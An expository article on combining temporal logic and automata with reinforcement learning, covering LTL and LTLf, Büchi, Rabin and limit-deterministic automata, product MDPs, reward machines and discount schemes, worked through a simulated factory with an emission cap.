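# Temporal logic, automata and budget limits for reinforcement-learning agents

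## Background: learning agents, rules about time and a factory with an emission cap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, called the agent, picks an action, its environment changes, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total reward. The method won wide attention with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists driving, manufacturing, finance and health care among its other uses.

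Work of that sort comes with rules, many of them about time. For example, a machine must stay off until an inspector has cleared it, or a plant must keep its total emissions for the month below a limit. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events. Computer scientists adopted it to reason about programs, and researchers now use it to train learning agents, restrain them and check them afterwards.

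### A factory as a decision problem

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates a factory that decides every morning how many units to make and which energy to use. The factory can make up to 3 units a day and hold up to 8 in stock. Demand switches at random between low and high from day to day. Making a unit costs 2 and emits 3 tonnes of CO2 with dirty energy, or costs 5 and emits half a tonne with clean energy. Each unit sells for 10, and each one left over at the end of the day costs 1 to store.

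The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines it as a tuple (S, s_init, A, P) and adds a reward function R and a discount factor γ when the agent earns rewards.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of states | stock and demand: 9 × 2 = 18 states |
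| s_init | the state at the start | for instance, no stock and low demand |
| A(s) | the actions open to the agent in state s | units made and type of energy: 4 × 2 = 8 actions |
| P(s, a, s′) | the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s | the chance of tomorrow's stock and demand, given today's and the day's production |
| R(s, a) | the reward for action a in state s | the day's expected profit |
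| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 0.95 |

"Markov" refers to a restriction on P. The probabilities for tomorrow depend on today's state and action and on nothing earlier.

If the factory starts the day with two units, makes two more with dirty energy and sells three, it takes in 30, pays 4 for production and 1 for storage, and makes a profit of 25. With clean energy, the profit would be 19. Each dirty unit emits 2.5 tonnes more CO2 than a clean one but brings in 3 more in profit, so an agent that considers only profit will always choose dirty energy.

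The discount factor settles how much the future counts. The agent maximises the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.95, a profit of 100 ten days from now counts as about 60 today, and a profit of 1 a day forever adds up to 20.

The agent's rule for choosing an action is its policy. Goodall and colleagues use the most general definition, in which a policy takes the whole history up to the present and returns a probability for each available action. A memoryless policy depends only on the present state. In large problems the policy is often a neural network, but for 18 states a table is enough. Goodall and colleagues note that memoryless policies are sufficient for earning the most reward in an MDP. They are no longer sufficient once the agent must also follow rules about time.

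If someone can write down P and R, they can calculate the best policy by linear programming or by dynamic programming, which sweeps repeatedly over all states and actions and improves its estimates of their long-run value. Otherwise, the agent has to learn from samples, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. Q-learning, a classic method of this kind, corrects one estimate after each sample. Rawat notes that dynamic programming converges to the optimum at a geometric rate, while learning converges much more slowly and only if the agent explores enough. In his simulations, exact calculation generally matches or beats learning where it is feasible. Learning is useful for problems that are too large to solve exactly, or easier to simulate than to write down.

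Exploration also affects safety, because an agent has to try an action to learn what it does, and some actions may do harm.

### Why the reward needs a memory

Suppose the authorities can issue an alert and, some days later, an all-clear, and the factory must not produce with dirty energy from the alert until the all-clear. The state now includes the day's announcement (alert, all-clear or nothing) as well as stock and demand, which makes 54 states. Suppose also that the probabilities of the three announcements are the same every morning, whatever came before.

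On Wednesday in each of two weeks, for example, the factory has four units in stock, demand is low, there is no announcement, and the factory makes two units with dirty energy. In the first week there has been no alert, so the rule allows this. In the second, an alert came on Monday and no all-clear has followed, so the same action breaks the rule. R gives both days the same reward because it takes only the current state and action as inputs, not the history. No choice of reward values can therefore deter dirty production in the second week without deterring it just as much in the first. A memoryless policy must also treat the two Wednesdays alike, so it either breaks the rule or gives up dirty energy on days when the rule allows it.

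Adding one yes-or-no entry to the state, "alert in force", fixes the problem. An alert switches it on and an all-clear switches it off. There are then at most 108 states. The two Wednesdays are now different states, so an ordinary reward can punish dirty production on one but not the other.

A competent modeller could have included the alert in the state from the beginning, since an MDP can carry any finite memory its designer thinks to give it. But the designer has to know which memory a rule requires. Goodall and colleagues give the example of a robot that must collect at least three items, then press a button exactly once, and after that stay out of a dangerous zone for ever. To decide what to do next, the robot needs to know its position on the grid, how many items it has collected and whether it has already pressed the button. With a dozen such rules, it is easy to make mistakes when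 adding memory by hand, which is why there is interest in automating the process. A reward that depends on the history is called a non-Markovian reward, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) describes a family of methods that start from a statement of the reward in temporal logic and automatically produce an equivalent ordinary MDP, which standard methods can then solve.

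Memory makes it possible to express the rule, but it does not ensure that the agent obeys it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that penalties for unsafe actions can make an agent safer, but do not guarantee that it will never choose an unsafe action, even once it has stopped exploring and acts on the best of its knowledge. The penalty is subtracted from the profits, so a large enough profit can outweigh it.

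### Labels, traces and three tools

Stating a rule precisely requires labels for what happened each day. A label is a yes-or-no fact about a step, such as "alert", "all-clear", "dirty" or "order". Some labels, like "alert", depend only on the state, but "dirty" depends on what the factory does, so labels are attached to the day's state and action together.

A run of the factory leaves behind a sequence of such facts, its trace. Here is one working week, with the labels that hold on each day:

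{alert}, { }, {dirty}, {all-clear}, {dirty}

The rule fails on Wednesday. Friday's dirty production is allowed because the all-clear came on Thursday. The trace does not include stock or profit, so two runs with very different profits can have the same trace. This keeps rules short, but a rule can only refer to things that somebody has labelled. In *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021), the rewards themselves depend on traces. The agent collects a given amount when its history so far satisfies a given temporal formula.

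The formulas are written in temporal logic, usually linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas are built from labels, the ordinary connectives "not", "and" and "or", and the time operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". A formula is either true or false for a given trace.

An automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, provides this memory. It reads the trace one day at a time and updates its state after each day. Three states are enough for the alert rule: "no alert in force", "alert in force" and "rule broken". The extra entry that fixed the reward function above is a small automaton of this kind, and procedures exist to construct such automata automatically from formulas.

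The third tool, a model checker, checks whether a system satisfies a formula. *Model Checking* (2009), the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes its parts: a language for the specification, a way to encode the system as a state machine, and a procedure that searches the state space exhaustively. If the formula fails, most model checkers return a counterexample, a run that shows the failure. A model checker covers every run the model allows, not just those someone has tested. For a factory with random demand, the useful result is often the probability that a run breaks the rule. The persistent difficulty is the size of the state space, since even a counter with n binary digits has 2ⁿ states.

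Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic for reasoning about software such as operating systems, which is not supposed to halt and so cannot be judged by its final output. In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France independently developed model checking. Temporal logic was applied to decision-making agents at least as early as 1996, in "Rewarding Behaviors", a conference paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove that *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (2013) cites. More recently, *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) reports a method for learning agents that outperforms automaton-based methods on rules in linear temporal logic (LTL) without access to the automaton. The method also learns patterns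 that no finite automaton can recognize, such as a run of a's followed by exactly as many b's.

### Three rules for the factory

The production and emission figures above are Rawat's. His factory does face a limit on emissions, but a different one from the cap below, and the following three rules are additions for illustration:

1. No dirty production from an alert until the all-clear.
2. Every order is eventually delivered.
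3. Emissions come to at most 30 tonnes in a ten-day period.

The alert rule is what computer scientists call a safety property. It forbids something bad from happening, and any violation happens on a definite day.

The delivery rule requires a small change to the model. In Rawat's simulation, demand beyond the available stock is a lost sale. Here, an order that the factory cannot fill at once stays open until the factory delivers the goods. The rule has the same form as Pnueli's requirement that an operating system eventually grant every request. It is a liveness property, which means it requires that something good eventually happen. The rule sets no deadline, so a hundred-day wait does not prove a violation, because the factory may still deliver on day 101. Pnueli knew that people also care whether the answer takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but he deliberately left such quantitative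 questions aside.

The emission cap is a quantitative limit of 30 tonnes over ten days. No single day can break it alone, because a day's emissions are at most 9 tonnes, from three dirty units. Ten such days would emit 90 tonnes, three times the limit, while ten days of full production with clean energy would emit 15. If the factory makes all thirty units it has capacity for, up to six of them can be dirty, because 6 × 3 + 24 × 0.5 = 30. Those six dirty units add 18 in profit over an all-clean plan, and they must be made on days with no alert in force.

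The rules also conflict. A factory that makes nothing obeys the alert rule and the emission cap but eventually fails to deliver its customers' orders. One that fills every order using the cheapest energy may exceed the cap within four days. To do well under all three rules, the agent must know each morning whether an alert is in force, what it still owes customers, and how many tonnes it has already emitted in the period. A state made up of stock and demand includes none of this information.

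## How a formula becomes an automaton and joins the environment

An algorithm converts a rule's formula into an automaton, which gives the factory's agent the memory it lacks. But the automaton can be very large, and some rules need a type of automaton that causes problems when the environment is random.

### The language

An infinite trace is a sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, …, where wᵢ is the set of labels that hold on day i. In formulas, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and → "if … then". The table gives the meaning of a label and of each time operator.

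| Formula | Name | Holds on day i if |
|---|---|---|
| p | label | p is in wᵢ |
| X φ | next | φ holds on day i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds on some day j ≥ i, and φ holds on every day from i to j − 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds on some day j ≥ i |
| G φ | always | φ holds on every day j ≥ i |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or G φ holds |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds on day 0. Only X and U are basic, because F φ abbreviates true U φ and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. The order of the operators matters. If the factory forever uses dirty energy every second day, GF dirty ("again and again") is true and FG dirty ("every day from some day on") is false.

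The alert rule becomes G(alert → (¬dirty W clear)), where "clear" means the all-clear. It forbids dirty production from the day of the alert and allows it again on the day of the all-clear. Using U instead of W would also require an all-clear to follow eventually. The factory does not control the all-clear, so it could produce cleanly forever and still break the rule.

The delivery rule becomes G(order → F delivered). Here "delivered" should hold on days that end with no order outstanding. LTL cannot match deliveries to orders, and if the label held after any shipment at all, one shipment would discharge every order before it. (This is a little stricter than the rule in words, since a factory could fill each order in turn and never have an empty order book.)

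LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but evaluates formulas on finite traces, so it suits runs that end, such as a ten-day emission period. "Eventually" means by the last day, and X φ is false on the last day because there is no next day. The weak version of "next", N φ = ¬X¬φ, is true on that day. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that some familiar formulas change their meaning completely. GF φ and FG φ both mean "φ holds on the last day", so the factory that alternates between dirty and clean energy satisfies both or neither, depending on when the run stops. G(order → F delivered) keeps a sensible meaning, that the factory delivers every order by the last day.

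De Giacomo and Vardi also recall that LTLf is less expressive than finite automata. For example, no LTLf formula is true of exactly the traces with an even number of days, although a two-state automaton can check this. They propose LDLf, which adds regular expressions and is as expressive as finite automata. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is no harder in LDLf than in LTLf.

### Safety and liveness

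Goodall and colleagues define safety through bad prefixes. A finite trace is a bad prefix for a rule if every infinite trace that begins with it violates the rule. A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. A rule is a liveness property if every finite trace can be extended to an infinite trace that satisfies the rule, so a liveness property has no bad prefixes.

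The alert rule is a safety property. Every violation includes a day of dirty production with an alert on that day or earlier and no all-clear since the alert. No continuation of the trace after that day can undo the violation.

The delivery rule is a liveness property because any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it by having "delivered" hold on every later day. It is not a safety property, because a trace with one order and no delivery violates the rule without having a bad prefix.

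The emission cap is also a safety property if the labels record each day's emissions. Emissions are never negative, so once the total passes 30 tonnes, it stays above the cap. Four days at 9 tonnes each form a bad prefix because they total 36 tonnes. The cap is difficult to express in LTL because tracking the total takes a lot of memory and LTL has no addition. A budget counter handles this better than a formula.

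Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, if the factory must obey both the alert rule and the delivery rule, some violations have a bad prefix and others do not.

Goodall and colleagues also give a shortcut. A formula is a safety property if it uses only labels, negated labels, ∧, ∨, X and G. They leave out U because F φ is the same as true U φ. A formula with other operators may still be a safety property. For example, the alert rule uses W, which is not on their list either, but it passes the test by bad prefixes.

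### Translating the alert rule by hand

Every safety formula has a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that detects its bad prefixes. A DFA consists of a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a set of accepting states and a function δ that gives exactly one next state δ(q, σ) for each state q and set of labels σ. In a monitor for a safety rule, reaching an accepting state means that a violation has occurred.

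The translation rests on two identities that split a formula into a part about today and a part about tomorrow. Write A for the whole rule and B for ¬dirty W clear. Then

A = (alert → B) ∧ X A

B = clear ∨ (¬dirty ∧ X B)

At the end of each day, we replace each label with true or false, simplify, and remove the X from what is left. The result is the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, if the first day's labels are {alert}, the first line becomes B ∧ X A. In the second line, "clear" and "dirty" are both false, so B becomes X B. Together these give X B ∧ X A, and removing the X's leaves B ∧ A for the second day.

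Each different remaining formula becomes a state. The alert rule has three: A (no alert pending), B ∧ A (alert pending) and false (violated).

| State | Labels of the day | Remaining formula | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: no alert pending | no alert | A | q₀ |
| q₀ | alert and clear | A | q₀ |
| q₀ | alert, no clear, no dirty | B ∧ A | q₁ |
| q₀ | alert and dirty, no clear | false | q₂ |
| q₁: alert pending | clear | A | q₀ |
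| q₁ | no clear, no dirty | B ∧ A | q₁ |
| q₁ | dirty, no clear | false | q₂ |
| q₂: violated | anything | false | q₂ |

Three labels make eight possible sets, so the automaton's three states have 24 transitions in total, which the table groups into eight rows. The authorities never issue an alert and an all-clear on the same day, but a DFA needs a next state for every set of labels, including impossible ones.

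If a second alert arrives while the first is pending, the procedure yields B ∧ B ∧ A, which simplifies to B ∧ A again. Recognising such repetitions keeps the automaton finite. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) explains that this kind of rewriting never creates new temporal subformulas, only new Boolean combinations of those in the original formula. The alert rule has two temporal subformulas, A and B, which allow at most 2^(2²) = 16 different combinations. Only three occur here.

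The working week from the previous section is {alert}, { }, {dirty}, {all-clear}, {dirty}. The automaton moves from q₀ to q₁ on Monday, stays there on Tuesday and enters q₂ on Wednesday. Thursday's all-clear does not return it to q₀. If the factory had stayed clean on Wednesday, the automaton would have returned to q₀ on Thursday and remained there on Friday.

The same table works for LTLf if N replaces X in the identities. A finite trace satisfies the rule if it ends in q₀ or q₁.

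### A rule that no finite trace can settle

The same procedure applied to G(order → F delivered) gives two states. In p₀ nothing is outstanding, and in p₁ the remaining formula is the original rule plus F delivered. The automaton moves from p₀ to p₁ on a day with an order and no delivery, and returns to p₀ on a day when "delivered" holds. On all other days it stays in its current state. No state represents a violation, because no remaining formula simplifies to false.

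The automaton is in p₁ while an order is open, whether or not the factory ever fills it, so we can't tell from a finite part of an infinite run whether the run satisfies the formula. If the run is finite, we only need to check whether it ended in p₀.

An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance depends on which states keep recurring. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if its run visits marked states infinitely often. With p₀ marked, this condition is equivalent to the delivery rule, because a run that visits p₀ only finitely often stays in p₁ from some day on, with an order that the factory never fills. Some authors mark transitions instead of states, and converting between the two conventions takes little computation.

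This Büchi automaton is deterministic, but some rules have no deterministic Büchi automaton. One example is FG ¬dirty, which requires the factory to phase out dirty energy but sets no deadline. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton existed for this rule. If we feed it clean days, it must eventually reach a marked state, because every trace that stays clean from some day on satisfies the rule. If we then insert one dirty day and return to clean days, it must reach a marked state again for the same reason. Repeating this forever produces a trace with infinitely many dirty days, which violates the rule. The automaton still accepts this trace, because it passes through marked states infinitely often.

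A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can be built for the phase-out, which requires the factory to eventually give up dirty energy for good. Such an automaton may have several possible next states for the same labels, and it accepts a trace if at least one of the possible runs is accepting. In the phase-out automaton, a run can stay in the first state whatever the factory does. On any clean day it may move to a marked state, where a single dirty day ends the run. If the factory gives up dirty energy, a run that moves after the last dirty day is accepting.

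### Choices in a random environment

Nondeterministic automata work well for checking systems without probabilities. The classical method, summarised in *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013), builds a Büchi automaton for the negation of the formula and searches for a run of the system that the automaton accepts. This search can choose the automaton's moves based on the whole run, but an agent in a random environment has to choose them before it knows how the run will continue.

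*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of this problem. Its automaton accepts every infinite sequence of the letters a and b, but a run must predict each letter before reading it. Every sequence has an accepting run, the one whose predictions are all correct. If a fair coin chooses the letters, however, the probability that the first n predictions are all correct is (1/2)ⁿ, and the probability that every prediction is correct is 0. The sequence therefore belongs to the automaton's language with probability 1, but an agent steering the automaton produces an accepting run with probability 0, whatever its strategy.

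The computed probability can be too low but never too high. An underestimate can leave a learner with no useful signal from a rule that it could easily satisfy. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if the computed and true probabilities agree in every finite MDP. Deterministic automata always qualify because they offer no choice of transitions.

One solution is therefore to use a deterministic automaton with a more expressive acceptance condition. A deterministic Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. The phase-out needs two states, "last day dirty" and "last day clean", and one pair, which requires the run to visit the dirty state only finitely often and the clean state infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin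 automaton.

Another option is to keep the Büchi condition and restrict the choices. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) has an initial part and a final part, with all marked states or transitions in the final part. Once a run enters the final part, it cannot leave and has no more choices. The phase-out automaton above has this form once we add a dead state for runs cut short by a dirty day. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) gives an LDBA for the slightly harder formula FG a ∨ FG b, where the jump into the final part also settles which of the two labels must hold for ever.

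The agent doesn't need to predict the future to jump, because it can wait until the run's long-term behavior is settled. In a finite MDP with a finite-memory policy, a run enters, with probability 1, a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. From then on, only the labels of those states can occur. The agent loses nothing by waiting until then, because rules like FG ¬dirty concern only the long run.

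Not every LDBA allows such a late jump. Hahn and colleagues note that the usual constructions produce suitable automata, but Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) warn in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* that some others are unsuitable for computing probabilities.

According to Esparza and colleagues, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis introduced LDBAs, building on work by Vardi, to decide whether a system satisfies a formula with probability 1. For a long time afterwards, most researchers preferred Rabin automata, mainly because these can also be used to compute the probability when it is less than 1. Newer translations have removed that advantage. LDBAs are also preferable for reinforcement learning because rewards are easier to attach to a Büchi condition than to Rabin pairs.

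LDBAs can also make learning difficult. Hahn and colleagues observe that a standard construction can offer exponentially many jumps, and that a run cannot recover from a wrong one. A model checker finds the right jump easily by computing backwards from the accepting states, but a learner has to try the jumps. They propose "slim" automata, which never offer more than two next states. These automata are not limit-deterministic, but Hahn and colleagues prove that they are good for MDPs.

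### How large the automata get

For a formula of length n, a nondeterministic Büchi automaton may need a number of states exponential in n, and making it deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata* gives a lower bound of 2^(2^Ω(n)) on the deterministic automaton's number of states, which matches the known upper bound of 2^(2^O(n)). At n = 5, 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds four billion.

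In the worst case, an LDBA is still doubly exponential in the size of the formula, although Hasanbeig and colleagues cite an exponential construction for formulas in which no "until" occurs inside an "always".

With finite traces, the DFA can in the worst case still be doubly exponential in size, although *A Tableau Construction for Finite Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2019) gives a nondeterministic automaton with at most 2ⁿ states. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) first turns the formula into an alternating automaton, which can follow several requirements at once, then into a nondeterministic one and finally into a DFA. Each DFA state is the set of states that the nondeterministic automaton could be in. A learner doesn't have to keep the whole DFA in memory, because it can store the current set and compute the next one when the day's labels arrive.

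An automaton's size depends on what the rule requires it to track, and a small change in wording can make a large difference. *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* computes the smallest possible Büchi automata for two families of formulas. Suppose the factory has ten customers. "Serve each of them at least once" (F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F p₁₀) needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, because the automaton has to record which customers have been served. "Serve each of them again and again" (GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF p₁₀) needs only 11, because the automaton can check for customer 1, then customer 2 and so on. It can ignore a customer served out of order, since that customer must be served again later.

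*Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that using formulas that look backwards in time saves one exponential in building the DFA. The alert rule can be written this way, as "no dirty production if an alert has come and no all-clear has followed it". The saving applies only to rules written this way from the start, because converting an existing LTLf formula into a backward-looking one itself takes a lot of computation.

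In practice, the worst case seems to be rare for the short formulas that people write. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the DFA of an LTLf formula as "often quite small in practice" but gives no supporting measurements. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) provides some indirect evidence, reporting that tools for building DFAs did better than tools for building nondeterministic automata, despite the extra exponential in theory. Some tools also split a conjunction and translate each part separately.

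*Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) describes two common ways to turn an LTLf formula into a DFA. One is to rewrite the formula in first-order logic and give it to the program MONA. The other is to translate it as an LTL formula with the library Spot and then trim the result. For full LTL, Esparza and colleagues compared their translation, which goes through LDBAs, with Spot's. Theirs did better on several sets of formulas, including examples from a 2016 synthesis competition, and was competitive on random ones.

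Obtaining suitable small automata was long an obstacle in probabilistic model checking, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024). The widely used model checker PRISM now includes ready-made automata for the most common properties and can call external translators for the rest. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) presents a way to reuse the DFA technology for LTLf on formulas about infinite traces, implemented on top of Spot, but the doubly exponential worst case remains.

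### The product

To join an automaton to an environment, run the two side by side and treat the pair of their states as one state. Let the environment be an MDP with states S, start state s_init and transition probabilities P, and let L(s, a) be the set of labels that hold when the agent takes action a in state s. The product with a DFA has

- states (s, q), one for each s in S and q in Q
- start state (s_init, q₀)
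- in state (s, q), the same actions as in s
- transition probabilities P⊗((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a)), and 0 otherwise

The environment moves as it did before, and the automaton changes state according to the labels. Since δ gives exactly one q′, the probabilities still add up to 1. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the product is also an MDP.

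Definitions differ in what they attach labels to. Goodall and colleagues attach them to states, so their automaton reads the start state's label before the agent acts. In their example, the rule is G(a → X b) and the start state is labelled with both a and b, so b is already required in the next state when the agent makes its first decision. The action then leads with probability 0.7 to a state with b and with probability 0.3 to a state without it, where the automaton registers a violation. In the factory, "dirty" depends on the action, so the automaton moves only after the agent has chosen one.

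The factory with announcements has 54 states and the alert automaton has three, so their product has 162 states. Suppose low demand is one unit a day and demand stays at the same level overnight with probability 0.8. Each morning brings an alert with probability 0.1, an all-clear with probability 0.2 and no announcement with probability 0.7. In the table, each state is written as stock, demand, announcement and automaton state.

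| Product state | Action | Labels | One possible next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, low, alert, q₀) | 1 clean unit | {alert} | (4, low, none, q₁) | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| (4, low, none, q₁) | 2 clean units | { } | (5, low, all-clear, q₁) | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| (5, low, all-clear, q₁) | 2 dirty units | {clear, dirty} | (6, low, none, q₀) | 0.56 |
| (4, low, none, q₁) | 2 dirty units | {dirty} | (5, low, none, q₂) | 0.56 |
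| (4, low, none, q₀) | 2 dirty units | {dirty} | (5, low, none, q₀) | 0.56 |

The last two rows are the two Wednesdays from the previous section, which now differ in the automaton's state. The factory has broken the alert rule exactly when the automaton is in q₂, so checking the rule requires only the present state, not the whole history. For any safety rule, the probability of a violation is the probability of reaching such a state. For the delivery rule, with the order book added to the environment's state, the probability of a violation is the probability of visiting p₀ only finitely often. The automata for the two rules can run together, with 3 × 2 = 6 combined states.

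With an LDBA, the agent also has to decide when to jump. Hasanbeig and colleagues add an action to the product for each possible jump, which changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. Hahn and colleagues instead give every action two parts, the environment's action and the automaton's next state. The agent must pick both parts before it sees the environment's next state, which makes the coin example easy to understand.

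### What the agent has to remember

A memoryless policy in the product chooses an action from the pair (s, q). The environment contains no q, but anyone who knows the history can work it out. Suppose the agent has passed through s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t. Start the automaton in q₀ and let it read L(s₀, a₀), L(s₁, a₁) and so on, up to yesterday's labels. This gives exactly one state q_t. The corresponding policy in the environment is

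π(a | s₀, a₀, …, s_t) = π⊗(a | s_t, q_t)

where π⊗ is the policy in the product. It depends on the history, but only through q_t, which takes one of three values for the alert rule. It is therefore a policy with finite memory. At every step, both policies choose each action with the same probability, and the environment responds with the same probabilities. A run in the factory and its counterpart in the product are thus equally likely, and so the chance of keeping the rule is the same in both.

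To implement this, the factory's controller only has to store one of three values, update it every evening from the transition table, and look up the next morning's action based on the stock, the demand, the announcement and that value.

In a finite product, some memoryless policy achieves the highest possible probability of staying out of q₂, so memory beyond the automaton's state would not improve the chance of keeping the rule. Some memoryless policy is also optimal for visiting marked states infinitely often. The product is an ordinary MDP, so dynamic programming and Q-learning apply to it without modification once it has a reward.

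## Rewarding an agent for following the automaton

The product records whether the factory is keeping a rule, but this affects the agent's behaviour only if the reward depends on it. Attaching a reward to each of the automaton's transitions is enough for simple rules, though the obvious rewards can favour the wrong policy when a rule is about long-run behaviour.

### Reward machines and restraining bolts

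In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the "reward machine", an automaton that issues rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a tuple (U, u₀, δ_u, δ_r). U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the start state, δ_u gives the next machine state, and δ_r assigns a separate reward function R(s, a, s′) to each machine state. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one state.

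For the alert rule, the machine's reward can be the day's profit, minus a fine if the factory uses dirty energy while an alert is in force. If the fine is charged on entering q₂, the DFA's permanent "violated" state, the factory pays it once and can then ignore all later alerts for free. Suppose the factory makes two units every day, so that dirty energy saves it 6 a day. With the alert probabilities used earlier and γ = 0.95, a factory that starts to ignore alerts on a day when one is in force saves about 52 in the long run, so a one-off fine of 50 will not deter it. Returning the machine to "alert pending" after each violation and charging the fine every time works better, because any fine above 6 is then enough.

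De Giacomo, Iocchi, Favorito and Patrizi apply the same idea in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019) to an agent that already has its own task and reward. A restraining bolt is a separate monitor with its own sensors and list of LTLf or LDLf formulas. It adds a reward or penalty to the agent's own reward, depending on which formulas the trace so far satisfies. The agent has to see the state of the bolt's automata, as in the product, but the agent's designer doesn't have to know what the bolt's labels mean.

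### Why counting successes fails

The delivery rule needs a different kind of reward. Its automaton has to visit marked states infinitely often, so an obvious choice is to give a reward of 1 for each visit.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two policies. The first reliably takes a marked transition every ten steps. The second is a gamble: with probability 0.5 it takes one at every step, and otherwise it never takes one. The reliable policy satisfies the rule with probability 1 and the gamble with probability 0.5, but the gamble earns five times as much reward per step on average. If the reliable policy's first marked transition comes at step ten, the gamble also earns more under discounting for every γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, for example, the gamble earns 10 and the reliable policy about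 1.6.

Discounting also causes errors. Suppose the agent's only reward is −1 when it breaks a safety rule. One policy breaks the rule today with probability 0.3 and never afterwards. Another is certain to break it in thirty days. With γ = 0.95, the expected losses are 0.3 and 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, so the agent chooses the second policy, even though its violation is certain. Raising γ to 0.99 corrects this case, but a certain violation 200 days away would still count as a loss of only 0.13. Any fixed discount factor fails if the violation is far enough in the future.

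Rabin automata do not avoid these difficulties. An early method by Sadigh and colleagues gives the agent a negative reward for visiting states in the first set of a Rabin pair and a positive reward for visiting states in the second. Hahn and colleagues show that this method may fail to find the optimal policy.

### A reward that works in the limit

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) solves the problem with two discount factors, γ_B for marked states and γ for all others. In the formulas below, s is a state of the product.

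R(s) = 1 − γ_B if s is marked, and 0 otherwise

Γ(s) = γ_B if s is marked, and γ otherwise

The agent maximises the expected value of

R(s₀) + Γ(s₀)R(s₁) + Γ(s₀)Γ(s₁)R(s₂) + …

The algorithm is Q-learning on the product:

1. Translate the formula into an LDBA.
2. Create a table Q with an entry for every product state and action, including the automaton's jumps.
3. In the current state, take the action with the highest entry or, with some probability, a random one.
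4. Observe the environment's next state and update the automaton's state from the labels. (After a jump, only the automaton's state changes.)
5. Replace Q(s, a) by (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[R(s) + Γ(s) · max Q(s′, a′)], where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over its actions a′, and α is the learning rate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, restarting the run from time to time. The final policy takes the action with the highest entry in each state.

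To see why there are two factors, suppose that γ = 1. A run that visits marked states b times earns 1 − γ_B^b, and a run that visits them infinitely often earns 1, however far apart the visits are. With γ_B = 0.99, a run that makes ten visits and then gets stuck earns about 0.1, although it violates the rule. Moving γ_B closer to 1 reduces this reward. But γ must be below 1, because otherwise Q-learning may converge to the wrong values. Waiting for the next marked state therefore lowers the total reward, and γ must be much closer to 1 than γ_B to keep that loss small.

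Bozkurt and colleagues use discount factors of γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these values, Hahn's reliable policy earns 0.99 and the gamble earns 0.5, close to their true probabilities of satisfying the rule. If both factors were 0.99, the reliable policy would earn only about 0.1, less than the gamble.

By their theorem, the value of every memoryless policy in the product converges to the probability that the policy satisfies the formula as γ and γ_B approach 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0, for example with γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ). A finite product has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a smallest gap between any two different probabilities. Once γ exceeds some threshold γ′ < 1, each policy's value differs from its probability by less than half this gap, so a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying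 the formula.

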